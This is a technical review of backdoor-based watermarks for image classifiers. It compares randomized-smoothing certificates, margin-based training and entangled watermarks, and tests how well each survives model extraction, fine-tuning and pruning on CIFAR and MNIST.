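Bansal and colleagues alternate between the two tasks. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), the network trains first on ordinary images, then on batches of trigger images. For each trigger batch, the procedure adds noise to the weights, computes the gradient (how the weights should change to better produce the secret labels), and removes the noise. It repeats this 100 times at each of 20 noise levels, which rise in equal steps from 0.05 to 1. It then averages the 2,000 gradients and applies the result to the clean weights as a single update. The average points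 towards weights that give the secret labels throughout the noisy region, whereas a single gradient at the clean weights would fit the trigger images only at that one point.

The procedure uses rising noise levels because adding a large amount of noise to all the weights at once makes training unstable. The method also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. To recover some of that accuracy, Bansal and colleagues begin embedding the watermark only after the first five epochs. They train an 18-layer residual network for 100 epochs on half of the data and keep the other half for the thief.

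### How far the certificate reaches

For CIFAR-10 networks with text-overlay triggers (which Bansal and colleagues call embedded content), the guaranteed median trigger-set accuracy depends on the radius and on σ as follows:

| Noise level σ | Test accuracy | Radius 0.6 | Radius 0.8 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.2 | Radius 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.00% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% | 0% |
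| 1.1 | 84.56% | 100% | 97% | 63% | 13% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 84.18% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 74% | 24% |

In the first row, the certificate of 100% at radius 0.6 means that roughly 73% of the noised copies gave every secret label, so they kept the whole watermark. The certificate of 5% at radius 1.2 means that about one copy in nine scored 5% or less, losing almost all of the watermark.

The certificate depends little on the type of trigger and more on the dataset. At a radius of 1 and σ = 1, it is 51% for text overlays, 47% for noise triggers and 35% for triggers from an unrelated dataset. On MNIST, the text-overlay certificate is 95% at a radius of 0.4, 47% at 0.6 and 3% at 0.8.

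Raising σ extends the certificate in two ways. First, the percentile depends on ε/σ, so a radius of 1.2 at σ = 1.2 uses the same 15.9% percentile as a radius of 1.0 at σ = 1. Second, the network trained with more noise keeps its secret answers better, so its certificate at radius 1.2 is 74%, compared with 51% for the σ = 1 network at radius 1.0. Test accuracy was 89.3% for an unwatermarked network and 86.00% for the watermarked one at σ = 1, and raising σ to 1.2 lowered it by another 1.82 percentage points. At σ = 1.5, training failed with the same settings, although Bansal and colleagues found others that worked.

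### The radius against real attacks

To judge whether a radius of 1 is large, Bansal and colleagues measured how far the weights can move before the network becomes useless. A 40-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network searched for the most damaging weight change within each radius. Test accuracy fell to 80.5% at a radius of 0.6, 67.1% at 1.0 and 8.4% at 1.8. Because 8.4% is no better than guessing, they argue that guarantees beyond 1.8 are meaningless, and that certified radii of 0.2 to 1.2 are therefore substantial.

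This argument is based on the damage in the worst direction, which a thief who wants a working classifier has good reason to avoid. Weights move much farther in actual attacks. In the first epoch of fine-tuning or distillation, they moved a distance of 1.56 to 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 17.58 to 20.35 at a rate of 0.001. After ten epochs of fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network at the higher rate, the distance was 45.73.

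Bansal and colleagues estimate that a thief leaves the certified region within 0.03 to 0.3 of an epoch, but it may take even less. They ran the attacks with Adam, an optimiser whose first step changes almost every weight by about the learning rate. An 18-layer residual network has about 11 million weights, so one such step at a rate of 0.001 covers a distance of about 3.3.

Bansal and colleagues defend the ℓ2 thief as a minimum requirement, because a watermark that fails within a small radius cannot withstand a thief who is free to go beyond it. They also point out that stronger attacks tend to move the weights further. Both points are reasonable, but they only show that a good watermark should pass the certificate's test. A network can pass it and still lose its watermark after a few hours of fine-tuning.

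### What survived fifty epochs

Bansal and colleagues ran the same removal attacks on the smoothed and plain watermarks. Each table cell gives the black-box trigger-set accuracy, then the white-box median over noised copies.

| Attack on the smoothed watermark, 50 epochs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.0001 | 59.38% / 100% | 9.40% / 100% | 23.44% / 100% |
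| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 54.70% / 100% | 10.94% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Distillation, hard labels | 50.00% / 100% | 81.25% / 100% | 12.5% / 5.00% |
| Distillation, soft labels | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96.88% / 98.44% |
| Distillation, hard labels, with a penalty on the weights | 32.81% / 0% | 27.00% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

In the black-box test, smoothing gave the clearest gain against hard-label distillation on CIFAR-10, where the smoothed watermark kept 81.25% trigger-set accuracy and the plain one 29.69%. Smoothing gave no gain against fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where the smoothed watermark kept 9.40% and 10.94% at the two learning rates and the plain one kept 17.20% and 14.06%. In the black-box figures after 50 epochs, the smoothed watermark's trigger-set accuracy is lower than the plain one's in three of the fifteen cases and equal in three others, although Bansal and colleagues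 describe it as consistently higher.

The white-box results are much stronger and exceed what the certificate guarantees. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning moved the weights far beyond the certified radius, yet the median watermark accuracy over noised copies was still 100%. The certificate has to hold for the most harmful change to the weights within that radius, and training on ordinary images seldom moves them in such a harmful direction.

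The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network gave only 9.40% of the secret answers without added noise, yet its noised copies typically gave all of them. The single-weight example can reproduce this. Suppose the network also gives no secret labels in a narrow pocket between −0.55 and −0.45, and the thief moves the weight to −0.5. The copy now fails the black-box test completely, but only about 4% of its noised copies land in the pocket, so the median remains 100%. Real networks seem to have such pockets. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) found that they could restore a watermark after fine-tuning by retraining the network on the owner's ordinary data, with no trigger images. For some trigger types, watermark accuracy returned to 100%, provided that fine-tuning had not moved the weights too far.

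The size of the noise is another part of the explanation. After ten epochs, the slower fine-tuning had moved the CIFAR-10 weights a distance of 8.45, which is about 0.0025 per weight over 11 million weights. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, far larger than the thief's changes, so noised copies of the fine-tuned network behave much like noised copies of the source model.

Noise this large also makes the white-box test harder to interpret. All the text-overlay triggers have the same secret label, so a noised network that gave this label to every picture would score 100%. The certificate rules out a missed copy within the radius, but does not limit false accusations. Bansal and colleagues assume that high trigger-set accuracy implies ownership, and prove only that the accuracy persists. Before relying on the median, an owner would need to check that independently trained networks score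 low on the same noisy test.

The attack with a penalty on the weights removed the white-box watermark on all three datasets. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes the weights further from their starting point. But the attack also used a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the rate used for hard-label distillation without the penalty, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty or the higher learning rate removed the watermark.

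Bansal and colleagues then ran eleven more attacks from a public toolkit on CIFAR-10 networks. They gave each attack an hour, roughly the time it takes to train the network from scratch, and counted the watermark as removed if it fell below 30% while test accuracy stayed above 82%. No attack removed both the black-box and white-box watermarks within the hour. Pruning and feature shuffling left both at 100%.

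An owner who can run both tests benefits from this, but an owner who can only query an API can run only the black-box test. Fine-tuning all layers brought the black-box accuracy below the threshold in 99 seconds and raised test accuracy by about 4 points, because the thief had extra data. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered images, took 530 seconds to bring it below the threshold and lowered test accuracy by 3.72 points.

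The white-box watermark failed under different attacks, and more quickly. Resetting the output layer and retraining it reduced the median over noised copies to 0% in 32 seconds, while the un-noised network still gave 100% of the secret answers. Fine-tuning only the output layer also brought the median to 0%, but took 813 seconds. The white-box signal therefore seems to depend heavily on the output layer, a very small part of the network that a thief can replace with little compute.

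### Why the certificate does not cover extraction

All of these attacks start from the source model's weights, but nothing in the training of an extracted surrogate pulls its weights towards the source's. The thief's queries constrain only the surrogate's answers, and many different sets of weights give the same answers. For instance, reordering the neurons in a layer can move a network far from its original weights without changing any output.

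Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*, measured how far surrogates end up from the source model. With 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, the average distance was 44.65 after soft-label extraction and 54.79 after hard-label extraction. On CIFAR-100 it was about 82 for both. The smallest of these averages is about 45 times the radius at which Bansal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 certificate had fallen to 51%. The comparison is rough because these networks are larger than the ones Bansal and colleagues certified.

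More computing power would not close this gap. To certify a radius of 44.65 with σ = 1, the owner would need to know the accuracy of the worst one in 10⁴³⁵ noised copies. Even if all 10,000 sampled copies gave every secret label, the owner could certify a radius of only about 3.3σ at 99% confidence, because that many samples can miss failures rarer than about 1 in 2,000. A million copies would extend this to only about 4.4σ. The owner would instead have to raise σ to about 13.5, but training already broke down at 1.5 under the usual settings.

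Bansal and colleagues concede that their scheme does not resist extraction. They point to a rival method that does, but its owner has to train 72 networks to build the trigger set. The certificate does not establish whether a surrogate will keep or lose the watermark, so only experiments such as those of Kim and colleagues can measure how much of it a surrogate keeps.

### Later certificates

Later work has changed how the certificate measures a thief's changes and what kind of model it protects. *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) starts from a weakness of Gaussian noise in networks with many weights. Euclidean distance is one of the ℓp distances, which give more importance to the largest individual changes as p increases. At p = ∞, the distance is the biggest change to any one weight.

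Changing every weight slightly is a small change when measured by the largest change to any one weight (the ℓ∞ norm), but it can be a large one in Euclidean distance. In a network of 11 million weights, a Euclidean radius of 1 covers an equal change to all the weights only if each moves by less than about 0.0003, and this limit shrinks as the network grows. Ren and colleagues replace the Gaussian smoothing with one based on mollifiers, smooth bump-shaped functions used to average out the jumps in a rough function. Their certified radius does not shrink as the number of weights grows, and it holds for every ℓp norm with p from 1 to infinity. They also use an approximation based on partial differential equations to avoid much of the sampling. The guarantee still covers only weights that start at the source model and stay near it, so it does not cover extraction.

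In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) extend certification to text-to-image diffusion models. They first show that a watermark's robustness to weight changes depends strongly on the direction of the change. For SleeperMark, an existing watermark for such models, a random change to the weights had to reach a size of 0.009 before detection dropped noticeably, while a change in the most harmful direction needed to reach only 0.0003.

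Cert-LAS varies the noise from layer to layer. The owner fine-tunes the model briefly, measures how far each layer's weights move on average, and adds more noise to the layers that this marks as fragile. The average squared noise level, weighted by the number of weights in each layer, must stay the same so that the total is comparable with uniform noise. For example, if one layer has 900 weights, another has 100, and the uniform noise level is 1, raising the small layer's level to 2 means lowering the large layer's to about 0.82. The certified region extends further in the layers with more noise and less far in the others, which helps if thieves mostly change the noisier layers.

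The watermark also avoids a trigger set, because a thief can often spot an odd trigger phrase in a prompt. Instead, the owner trains the model so that a private classifier assigns the model's pictures to a chosen wrong prompt. To test a suspected model, a trusted authority measures how often this happens under noise, compares the rate with that of an independently trained, unwatermarked model, and applies a statistical test to the difference. This comparison provides a check against false accusations, where Bansal and colleagues relied on an assumption. The authority still needs a copy of the suspect's weights, and the guarantee still holds only if the thief has changed them by a limited amount.

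## Margin-based watermarking: moving the decision boundary away from trigger samples

A surrogate trained from random weights ends up with weights far from the source model's, but it classifies ordinary images similarly. Kim and colleagues therefore work with distances between images instead of between weights. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two classes tie for the highest score, and an image's margin is the smallest change that moves it across that boundary. Their scheme trains the source model to give every trigger image a large margin, so that a surrogate with a slightly different boundary still assigns the image its secret label.

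Kim and colleagues attribute the plain watermark's failure to the very small margin that ordinary training leaves around the triggers. Extraction reproduces the decision boundary only approximately, and a small error near a trigger makes the extracted model assign the image its true class.

An earlier scheme, *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017), deliberately places its triggers near the boundary by altering training images slightly in the direction of another class. The model misclassifies half of these triggers and still gets the other half right. The owner then fine-tunes the model until it gives the true class for all of them. This changes the boundary only slightly, so the model loses little accuracy. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked model would get each trigger right half the time, so with 100 triggers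 they count the watermark as present if a model makes fewer than 42 errors.

They designed this for leaked copies of the weights. If Kim and colleagues' diagnosis is right, triggers this close to the decision boundary are a poor choice against extraction, which produces a new boundary. Kim and colleagues instead use unaltered photographs as triggers and alter them only during training.

### The min-max loss

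Let D be the ordinary training data, and let the m trigger images xᵢ have secret labels yᵢ′. Let h(x) be the answer of a network with weights θ, L its average loss on ordinary data, and ℓ the cross-entropy loss on a single image. The plain watermark minimises L(θ; D) plus the average of ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ′) over the triggers. Kim and colleagues replace the second part:

minimise over θ: L(θ; D) + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( h(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ′ )

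Here δ is a change to the image, not to the weights as in the smoothing certificate, and ε limits how much any one pixel value may change. The inner maximum finds the permitted change to the trigger image that makes the network worst at giving the secret label. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the network gives the secret label even then. If this succeeds, the network gives that label for every permitted change, so the boundary must lie at least ε away from the trigger. The positive number λ sets how much this term counts relative to the ordinary task.

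Adversarial training has the same min-max form. In the formulation given in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019), the maximum applies to every training image, with its true label. Kim and colleagues apply the maximum only to the triggers, with their wrong labels, and train on everything else normally.

### One training step

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so the owner approximates it with projected gradient ascent, which repeats the single step of the fast gradient sign method several times. For each trigger image, the owner starts with δ = 0 and moves every pixel value by a fixed step η in whichever direction raises the loss:

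δ ← δ + η · sign( ∇δ ℓ( h(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ′ ) )

The owner cuts any pixel change larger than ε back to ε and repeats the procedure K times. The owner then calculates the network's loss on each altered image with the secret label, adds λ times the average of these losses to the loss on a batch of ordinary images, and updates the weights once.

Kim and colleagues use five steps of 1/255 with ε = 5/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Digital images usually store 256 brightness levels, so each step changes a pixel by one level. Five steps can change it by at most five levels, so cutting the total change back to ε has no effect at these settings. The owner holds the 100 trigger images out of the ordinary CIFAR-10 training data and processes them in batches of 25. The source model is a 34-layer residual network trained for 200 epochs.

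Suppose a classifier gives a two-pixel image the score s = 40·x₁ − 20·x₂ − 9.6 and assigns the secret label whenever s is positive. The trigger image has both pixels at 0.5, so its score is 0.4. Each step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by one level (1/255), which reduces the score by 60/255, or 0.235. The classifier therefore still assigns the secret label after one step but not after two. The margin is 0.4/60, about 1.7 levels. After five steps the score is −0.78, and the loss has risen from 0.51 to 1.15.

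Training on the altered image pushes the weights towards the secret label harder than training on the original would. Suppose it raises the constant from −9.6 to −8.8. The trigger's score is now 1.2 and its margin 5.1 levels, so five steps no longer change the label. If a thief extracts a surrogate whose score near the trigger is 0.5 too low, the plainly trained trigger's score falls to −0.1 and it loses the secret label, while the margin-trained trigger's score falls to 0.7 and it keeps the label with a margin of 3 levels.

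The higher constant also gives the secret label to every ordinary image that used to score between −0.8 and 0, so the model makes more mistakes on its task.

### Why a margin might reach a surrogate

The thief's queries do not fall inside the enlarged regions either. A change of five brightness levels per pixel is barely visible, whereas two different photographs usually differ by far more at most pixels. The watermark can therefore reach the surrogate only if the larger margin also changes the source model's answers to ordinary images. In the two-pixel classifier it does, because the constant affects every input. A deep network could in principle bend its boundary only around each trigger.

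Learning to give the secret label even under worst-case alterations is probably harder than memorising the unaltered pictures. A network can recognise a single image by faint pixel patterns peculiar to it, but a worst-case alteration of every pixel can erase them. To keep giving the secret label, the network has to rely on sturdier features such as shapes and colours, which ordinary images of the secret class also have. The two-dimensional illustration by Kim and colleagues fits this account: after margin training, the trigger's internal representation lies among the points of its secret class, and the surrogate gives it the secret label. If this account is right, the scheme indirectly achieves the overlap that EWE builds into its loss.

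In theory, a surrogate need not inherit the source model's margin. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) point out in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that a surrogate can match the source exactly on every query and still behave differently close by, because nothing constrains how quickly its answers change around each query. Suppose both models give a score of 1 at some query, but the source's score falls by 10 for each unit of change in the image and the surrogate's by 100. The source's margin is then 0.1 and the surrogate's is 0.01.

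Shao and colleagues measured this with robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. On CIFAR-10, a network trained in the usual way on a robust model's outputs had a robust accuracy of 5.97%. Training it to also match the robust model's input gradients, which describe how the loss changes with each pixel, raised this to 17.81%.

Goldblum and colleagues found that distillation on unaltered images sometimes transfers robustness. On CIFAR-10, they distilled an adversarially trained 18-layer residual network with a robust accuracy of 44.46%. A copy of the same design scored 40.13%, and MobileNetV2, a small network of a different design, scored 38.21%. But MobileNetV2 scored only 5.46% when distilled from a much larger adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 45.75%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 28.36%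 to 1.30%. Whether a copy keeps the original's margins evidently depends on the model copied and on the dataset.

Watermarking is harder than the task in these experiments in one respect. Goldblum and colleagues' copies trained on the same kind of image whose margins they were supposed to inherit, whereas the triggers are mislabelled exceptions that the thief never sends. But the owner only needs the copy to give the unaltered trigger its secret label, so the copy can lose most of the margin without harming the watermark.

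### How much margin the surrogates had

Kim and colleagues estimated the triggers' margins in the source model and in surrogates from three kinds of extraction. They ran projected gradient ascent on the triggers, raising the limit on the perturbation until the prediction changed. The estimates are upper bounds, since a better search might find a smaller perturbation that also changes the prediction.

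| Model | Upper bound on the margin | In brightness levels | Share of the source's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.0232 ± 0.0011 | 5.9 | 100% |
| Surrogate, soft labels | 0.0094 ± 0.0006 | 2.4 | 41% |
| Surrogate, hard labels | 0.0078 ± 0.0008 | 2.0 | 34% |
| Surrogate, soft and true labels | 0.0080 ± 0.0005 | 2.0 | 34% |

The source model's margin is slightly above the five levels it was trained for, so the training worked as intended. The surrogates lost about three-fifths to two-thirds of that margin. Kim and colleagues conclude that surrogates partly copy the margin and that a larger margin goes with higher trigger-set accuracy.

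The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. The soft-label surrogate had the largest margin and the highest trigger-set accuracy, 82%. But the margins of the other two surrogates differed by less than the variation between runs, while their trigger-set accuracies were 51% and 73%. Something besides the average margin must account for that gap.

To support the first conclusion, the measurements would also need to include the margin of ordinary images in the same surrogates. Normally trained networks have small margins everywhere. In Goldblum and colleagues' tests, an undefended network with 94.75% test accuracy classified none of the attacked images correctly. A margin of two brightness levels may be no larger than that of any correctly classified image in such a network, in which case the surrogates inherited the secret label but little or none of the extra margin.

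### Margin size, loss weight and the number of triggers

Kim and colleagues varied the number of ascent steps from 1 to 8 and set ε to the same number of brightness levels. As the number of steps increases, the source model becomes less accurate on its task, but the surrogate keeps more of the watermark. Even with eight steps, the surrogate does not reach full trigger-set accuracy, because the source model cannot give every trigger a large enough margin.

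Raising λ from 0.25 to 4 has much the same effect. The surrogate keeps more of the watermark, but the source model becomes less accurate. The surrogate's trigger-set accuracy also varies more from run to run at high values of λ. Kim and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable because the secret labels contradict the training data. A larger margin extends the contradiction to more of the space around each trigger.

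Test accuracy may also miss part of the damage. *Reliable Model Watermarking* reports that wrongly labelled triggers, including those with random labels, teach a network shortcuts that make it much easier to fool with altered images. The paper lists Kim and colleagues' scheme among those whose side effects researchers tend to underestimate.

Trigger sets of 25 to 100 images left the source model accurate on CIFAR-10, but larger sets lowered its accuracy. An owner who keeps several trigger sets in reserve would therefore have to split about 100 images among them, for example into four sets of 25, and each smaller set would give weaker statistical evidence.

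### Which labels and which images

Kim and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on choosing the trigger labels at random. For each trigger image, they ranked the nine wrong classes by a normal classifier's confidence and used either the most likely or the least likely one as the secret label. In both cases the source model learned all the triggers, and the surrogate kept more of the watermark than with EWE.

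The freedom to give each trigger image any wrong label helps keep the trigger set secret. There are 9¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁵) ways to mislabel 100 given CIFAR-10 images, whereas a thief facing EWE on the same dataset has only 90 pairs of classes to guess from.

The choice of images matters more. Kim and colleagues tried triggers made by Mixup, which here means averaging several images pixel by pixel. They gave each blend a secret random label other than the true classes of its components, so a mix of a car and an aeroplane might be labelled a ship. The source model predicted the secret label for every blend, but its accuracy on the ordinary task fell sharply. Each surrogate's cell in the table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy, then trigger-set accuracy.

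| Model | Triggers from two images | Triggers from five images |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 79.28% / 100% | 44.80% / 100% |
| Surrogate, source's answers and true labels | 90.30% / 42% | 89.76% / 10% |
| Surrogate, queries from CIFAR-10 | 80.06% / 67% | 44.40% / 83% |
| Surrogate, queries from CIFAR-100 | 75.24% / 89% | 39.66% / 85% |

When each trigger sample blends five photographs, the source model misclassifies more than half of its test images, which no customer would accept. Such a blend contains traces of up to five classes, yet the network has to assign a different class to all the images near it. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to this stronger contradiction. A thief with true labels gets a network that is twice as accurate as the one it copied and retains almost none of the watermark.

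Pautov and colleagues also blend pairs of images, but they don't retrain the source model. They search for blends that the model already assigns to a class neither image belongs to, and use that class as the secret label.

### Thieves who filter, fine-tune or prune

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a thief could filter out the trigger images using an energy score calculated from the network's class scores. Low energy suggests that an image resembles the training data. In the source model, ordinary images averaged −7.75 and triggers −15.13. In two soft-label surrogates, the triggers that still worked also scored lower than ordinary images (−7.37 against −7.22 in one, −8.04 against −6.71 in the other). In a surrogate that also used true labels, the triggers that still worked scored slightly higher than ordinary images (−7.28 against −7.81).

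A filter that rejects high-energy images would therefore let nearly all working triggers through. But the source model's own triggers have unusually low energy, with about twice the usual energy score. A thief who copied the weights could filter out low-energy images instead, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

Fine-tuning copied weights for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, the owner's initial rate, reduced trigger-set accuracy from 100% to 82.33%. It also raised test accuracy from 87.81% to 90.64%, which gives a thief a reason to do it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the triggers with the smallest margins are lost. They also pruned the least active neurons of an extracted surrogate, and trigger-set accuracy dropped sharply only when test accuracy did too.

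Li, Maharana and Guo (2024), in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*, tested the margin scheme and a rival scheme of their own against fine-tuning and fine-pruning. Their verdict was less favourable: they concluded that the margin scheme does not effectively withstand either attack. Their source model was an 18-layer network trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training images, so the two results may differ because of the models as well as the attacks.

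A thief with true labels can also choose how much to rely on them. Kim and colleagues found that the watermark weakens as the surrogate's training gives less weight to the source model's answers. Their main text gives this weight as 0.3 in the experiments with true labels, but an appendix gives it as 0.7 for the same results. It is therefore unclear whether the surrogate with 73% trigger-set accuracy was trained mostly on the true labels or mostly on the source model's answers.

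### Thieves with other images

Most of Kim and colleagues' extraction experiments give the thief the owner's training images. To test a thief without them, they queried the source model with SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers. The source model classifies animals and vehicles, so house numbers were an inefficient way to copy it. The surrogate reached only 63.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 24 points below the source model, but still kept 72.00% of the secret labels.

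Li and colleagues gave the attacker the half of the CIFAR-10 training images that the owner had not used. The surrogate reproduced 46% of the secret labels after soft-label extraction and 10% after hard-label extraction, compared with 82% and 51% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. A surrogate extracted with SVHN queries reproduced 39% and had 82.53% test accuracy.

Li and colleagues say the margin scheme requires the thief to use the owner's training data. Kim and colleagues' SVHN result does not fit this claim, since SVHN's house numbers are much further from the owner's data than unused CIFAR-10 images. The lower figures may be partly due to a weaker source model, which had half as much training data and only 83.80% test accuracy.

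Kim and colleagues also devised an extraction attack that copies the boundary more closely. For each ordinary image x, the thief finds the small change δ that most alters the source model's output, then trains the surrogate to match the source model at x + δ. This surrogate gave the secret label on 98.33% of the triggers and reached 84.94% test accuracy.

A thief would have little reason to use this method, because the surrogate is about six points less accurate than an ordinary soft-label one, and finding δ as described requires the source model's gradients, which an API does not normally provide. But the result is evidence that a surrogate copies more of the watermark when it copies the decision boundary more faithfully. The surrogate learns from queries around each image how the source model's answers change there, which is the information that Shao and colleagues found missing from ordinary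 distillation.

### A thief with a different architecture

Kim and colleagues then changed the surrogate's design from the source model's 34-layer residual network to VGG11, an older convolutional network without skip connections. The thief still had the owner's training images and the source model's full class probabilities. The VGG11 surrogate reached 86.00% test accuracy, within two points of the source model, but gave the secret label on only 32.00% of the triggers, with a spread of 7.21 points.

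The residual surrogate that kept 82% learned from the same images and the same kind of answers, so the answers alone do not determine where the surrogate's boundary runs near a trigger. Many boundaries fit them, and the surrogate's architecture influences which one training finds. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) plotted decision boundaries and found that separate training runs of one architecture produced very similar boundaries, while changing the architecture visibly altered them.

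This weakens the claim that extraction copies the margin. The 82% is partly because source and surrogate were both 34-layer residual networks, which tend to generalize between queries in the same way. A thief can benefit from using a different architecture without knowing the owner's, though in this experiment the surrogate with a different architecture was about five points less accurate than the residual one.

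The owner still has a strong case against such a thief, because 32 matches in 100 is far more than an unwatermarked network or random guessing produces. But Kim and colleagues did not test VGG11 with hard labels or true labels, each of which reduces trigger-set accuracy even when the architecture stays the same.

Li and colleagues tested the same change and found a much smaller drop. Their VGG11 surrogate kept 43% of the margin scheme's secret labels, compared with 46% for a surrogate with the source model's architecture. The triggers that survived in their weaker setting may have been the ones tied to features that any architecture would learn. They report no spreads, so the three-point difference could also be chance, and a mismatched architecture could reduce the share of labels kept by anywhere from almost nothing to the 50 points that Kim and colleagues measured.

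## The three schemes under the same stealing attacks

The three groups tested their schemes on different networks, with different trigger images and against different attackers, so their scores are not directly comparable. Kim and colleagues ran the same stealing attacks on all three schemes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the other two groups' published code. Every source model and surrogate was a 34-layer residual network, and every owner had 100 trigger images. The attacker queried the source model with the owner's training images, without the triggers, and trained the surrogate from random weights.

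The stealing attacks were soft-label theft, hard-label theft, and a theft that combined soft labels with the images' true labels. The table gives the mean trigger-set accuracy over three runs and the spread between runs.

| Dataset and model | Entangled | Smoothed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, source model | 26.88 ± 8.22% | 95.67 ± 4.93% | 100.00 ± 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, surrogate, soft labels | 51.01 ± 5.58% | 7.67 ± 4.04% | 82.00 ± 1.00% |
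| CIFAR-10, surrogate, hard labels | 36.05 ± 6.48% | 6.33 ± 1.15% | 51.33 ± 4.93% |
| CIFAR-10, surrogate, soft and true labels | 1.64 ± 1.05% | 3.00 ± 0.00% | 72.67 ± 6.66% |
| CIFAR-100, source model | 68.14 ± 10.16% | 99.00 ± 1.73% | 100.00 ± 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, surrogate, soft labels | 30.90 ± 11.34% | 2.67 ± 1.53% | 70.67 ± 7.57% |
| CIFAR-100, surrogate, hard labels | 15.10 ± 5.64% | 4.33 ± 4.16% | 40.00 ± 8.89% |
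| CIFAR-100, surrogate, soft and true labels | 5.73 ± 3.42% | 2.00 ± 1.00% | 62.66 ± 10.12% |

The same surrogates had these accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Dataset and theft | Entangled | Smoothed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft labels | 83.97% | 88.93% | 91.17% |
| CIFAR-10, hard labels | 82.22% | 89.62% | 91.88% |
| CIFAR-10, soft and true labels | 88.88% | 90.14% | 93.05% |
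| CIFAR-100, soft labels | 53.00% | 65.66% | 67.66% |
| CIFAR-100, hard labels | 46.78% | 65.79% | 70.65% |
| CIFAR-100, soft and true labels | 63.73% | 64.99% | 70.24% |

The margin scheme kept the most secret labels in all six thefts. Its narrowest lead was 15 points, over the entangled scheme after hard-label theft on CIFAR-10. That is about three standard errors, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three runs. The smoothed watermark never kept more than 8% of its secret labels. The entangled watermark partly survived soft-label and hard-label theft but almost disappeared when the thief added true labels.

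Hard labels probably weaken a watermark because the source model has learned its training images, so its top answer for each is nearly always the true class. A surrogate trained on those answers learns much the same thing as a network trained on the original dataset. The full probabilities also show how the source model ranks the wrong classes, and some of the watermark's influence seems to pass through that ranking. This would explain why the margin scheme did better when the thief had both soft and true labels (72.67%) than when it had only hard labels (51.33%).

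The entangled scheme showed the opposite pattern, with 1.64% against 36.05%. Its CIFAR-10 surrogates were also less accurate than their source model after soft-label and hard-label theft, whereas the smoothed and margin surrogates were three to six percentage points more accurate than their source models. Perhaps the surrogate learns the entangled watermark along with the source model's mistakes, and training on the true labels then corrects both.

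The theft with true labels is less realistic than the other two, because a thief with a label for every training image could train a network without stealing anything. For this reason, Lukas and colleagues let their attackers have labels for at most a third of the data. The theft with true labels is still a useful stress test, but the entangled scheme's collapse under it matters less to an owner than its 36.05% against a thief with no labels.

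### How far to trust the comparison

Kim and colleagues designed the winning scheme and ran the comparison in a setting that suited it. Jia and colleagues had already found that entanglement was hardest in residual networks, and the comparison leaves out the small convolutional networks on which their scheme did best. The entangled scheme also needs tuning, because Jia and colleagues found that its results changed significantly with the pair of classes, the proportion of trigger batches and the choice of images to mark. Kim and colleagues report running the published code, but they don't report a similar search for their larger network. Their entangled source model gave the secret label on only 27% of trigger images on CIFAR-10, which makes it a weak baseline.

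However, there is no sign that they put the rival schemes at a disadvantage. Their entangled source model scored 68.14% on CIFAR-100, close to Jia and colleagues' 67.87%, and their surrogates kept more of the watermark than the original paper's did. The smoothed scheme's failure is unsurprising, since Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their watermark does not withstand extraction.

### Why the same scheme scores differently in different papers

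Reported results differ most for the smoothed watermark. Bansal and colleagues report that it kept 81.25% of its secret labels on CIFAR-10 after hard-label distillation, while Kim and colleagues report 6.33% after a hard-label attack. The soft-label figures are 100% and 7.67%. In the first experiment, the thief's copy started from the source model's weights, so it began with the whole watermark, and training on ordinary images would have had to erase it. In the second, the surrogate started from random weights and could acquire the watermark only through the source model's answers.

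Bansal and colleagues also trained for 50 epochs with small updates, while Kim and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with much larger ones. The starting weights are still the most important difference, because the certificate and the noisy training behind it apply only to networks near the source model.

The entangled scheme's results are harder to reconcile because all three groups trained their surrogates from random weights. Each cell in the last two columns gives the source model's score, then the surrogate's.

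| Experiment | Network | Thief's queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 18-layer residual | Owner's training images | 25.74%, 18.74% | 67.87%, 21.55% |
| Kim and colleagues, soft labels | 34-layer residual | Owner's training images | 26.88%, 51.01% | 68.14%, 30.90% |
| Lee and colleagues | 18-layer residual | Half the test images, plus images from the other CIFAR dataset | 15.54%, 52.02% | 62.76%, 35.68% |

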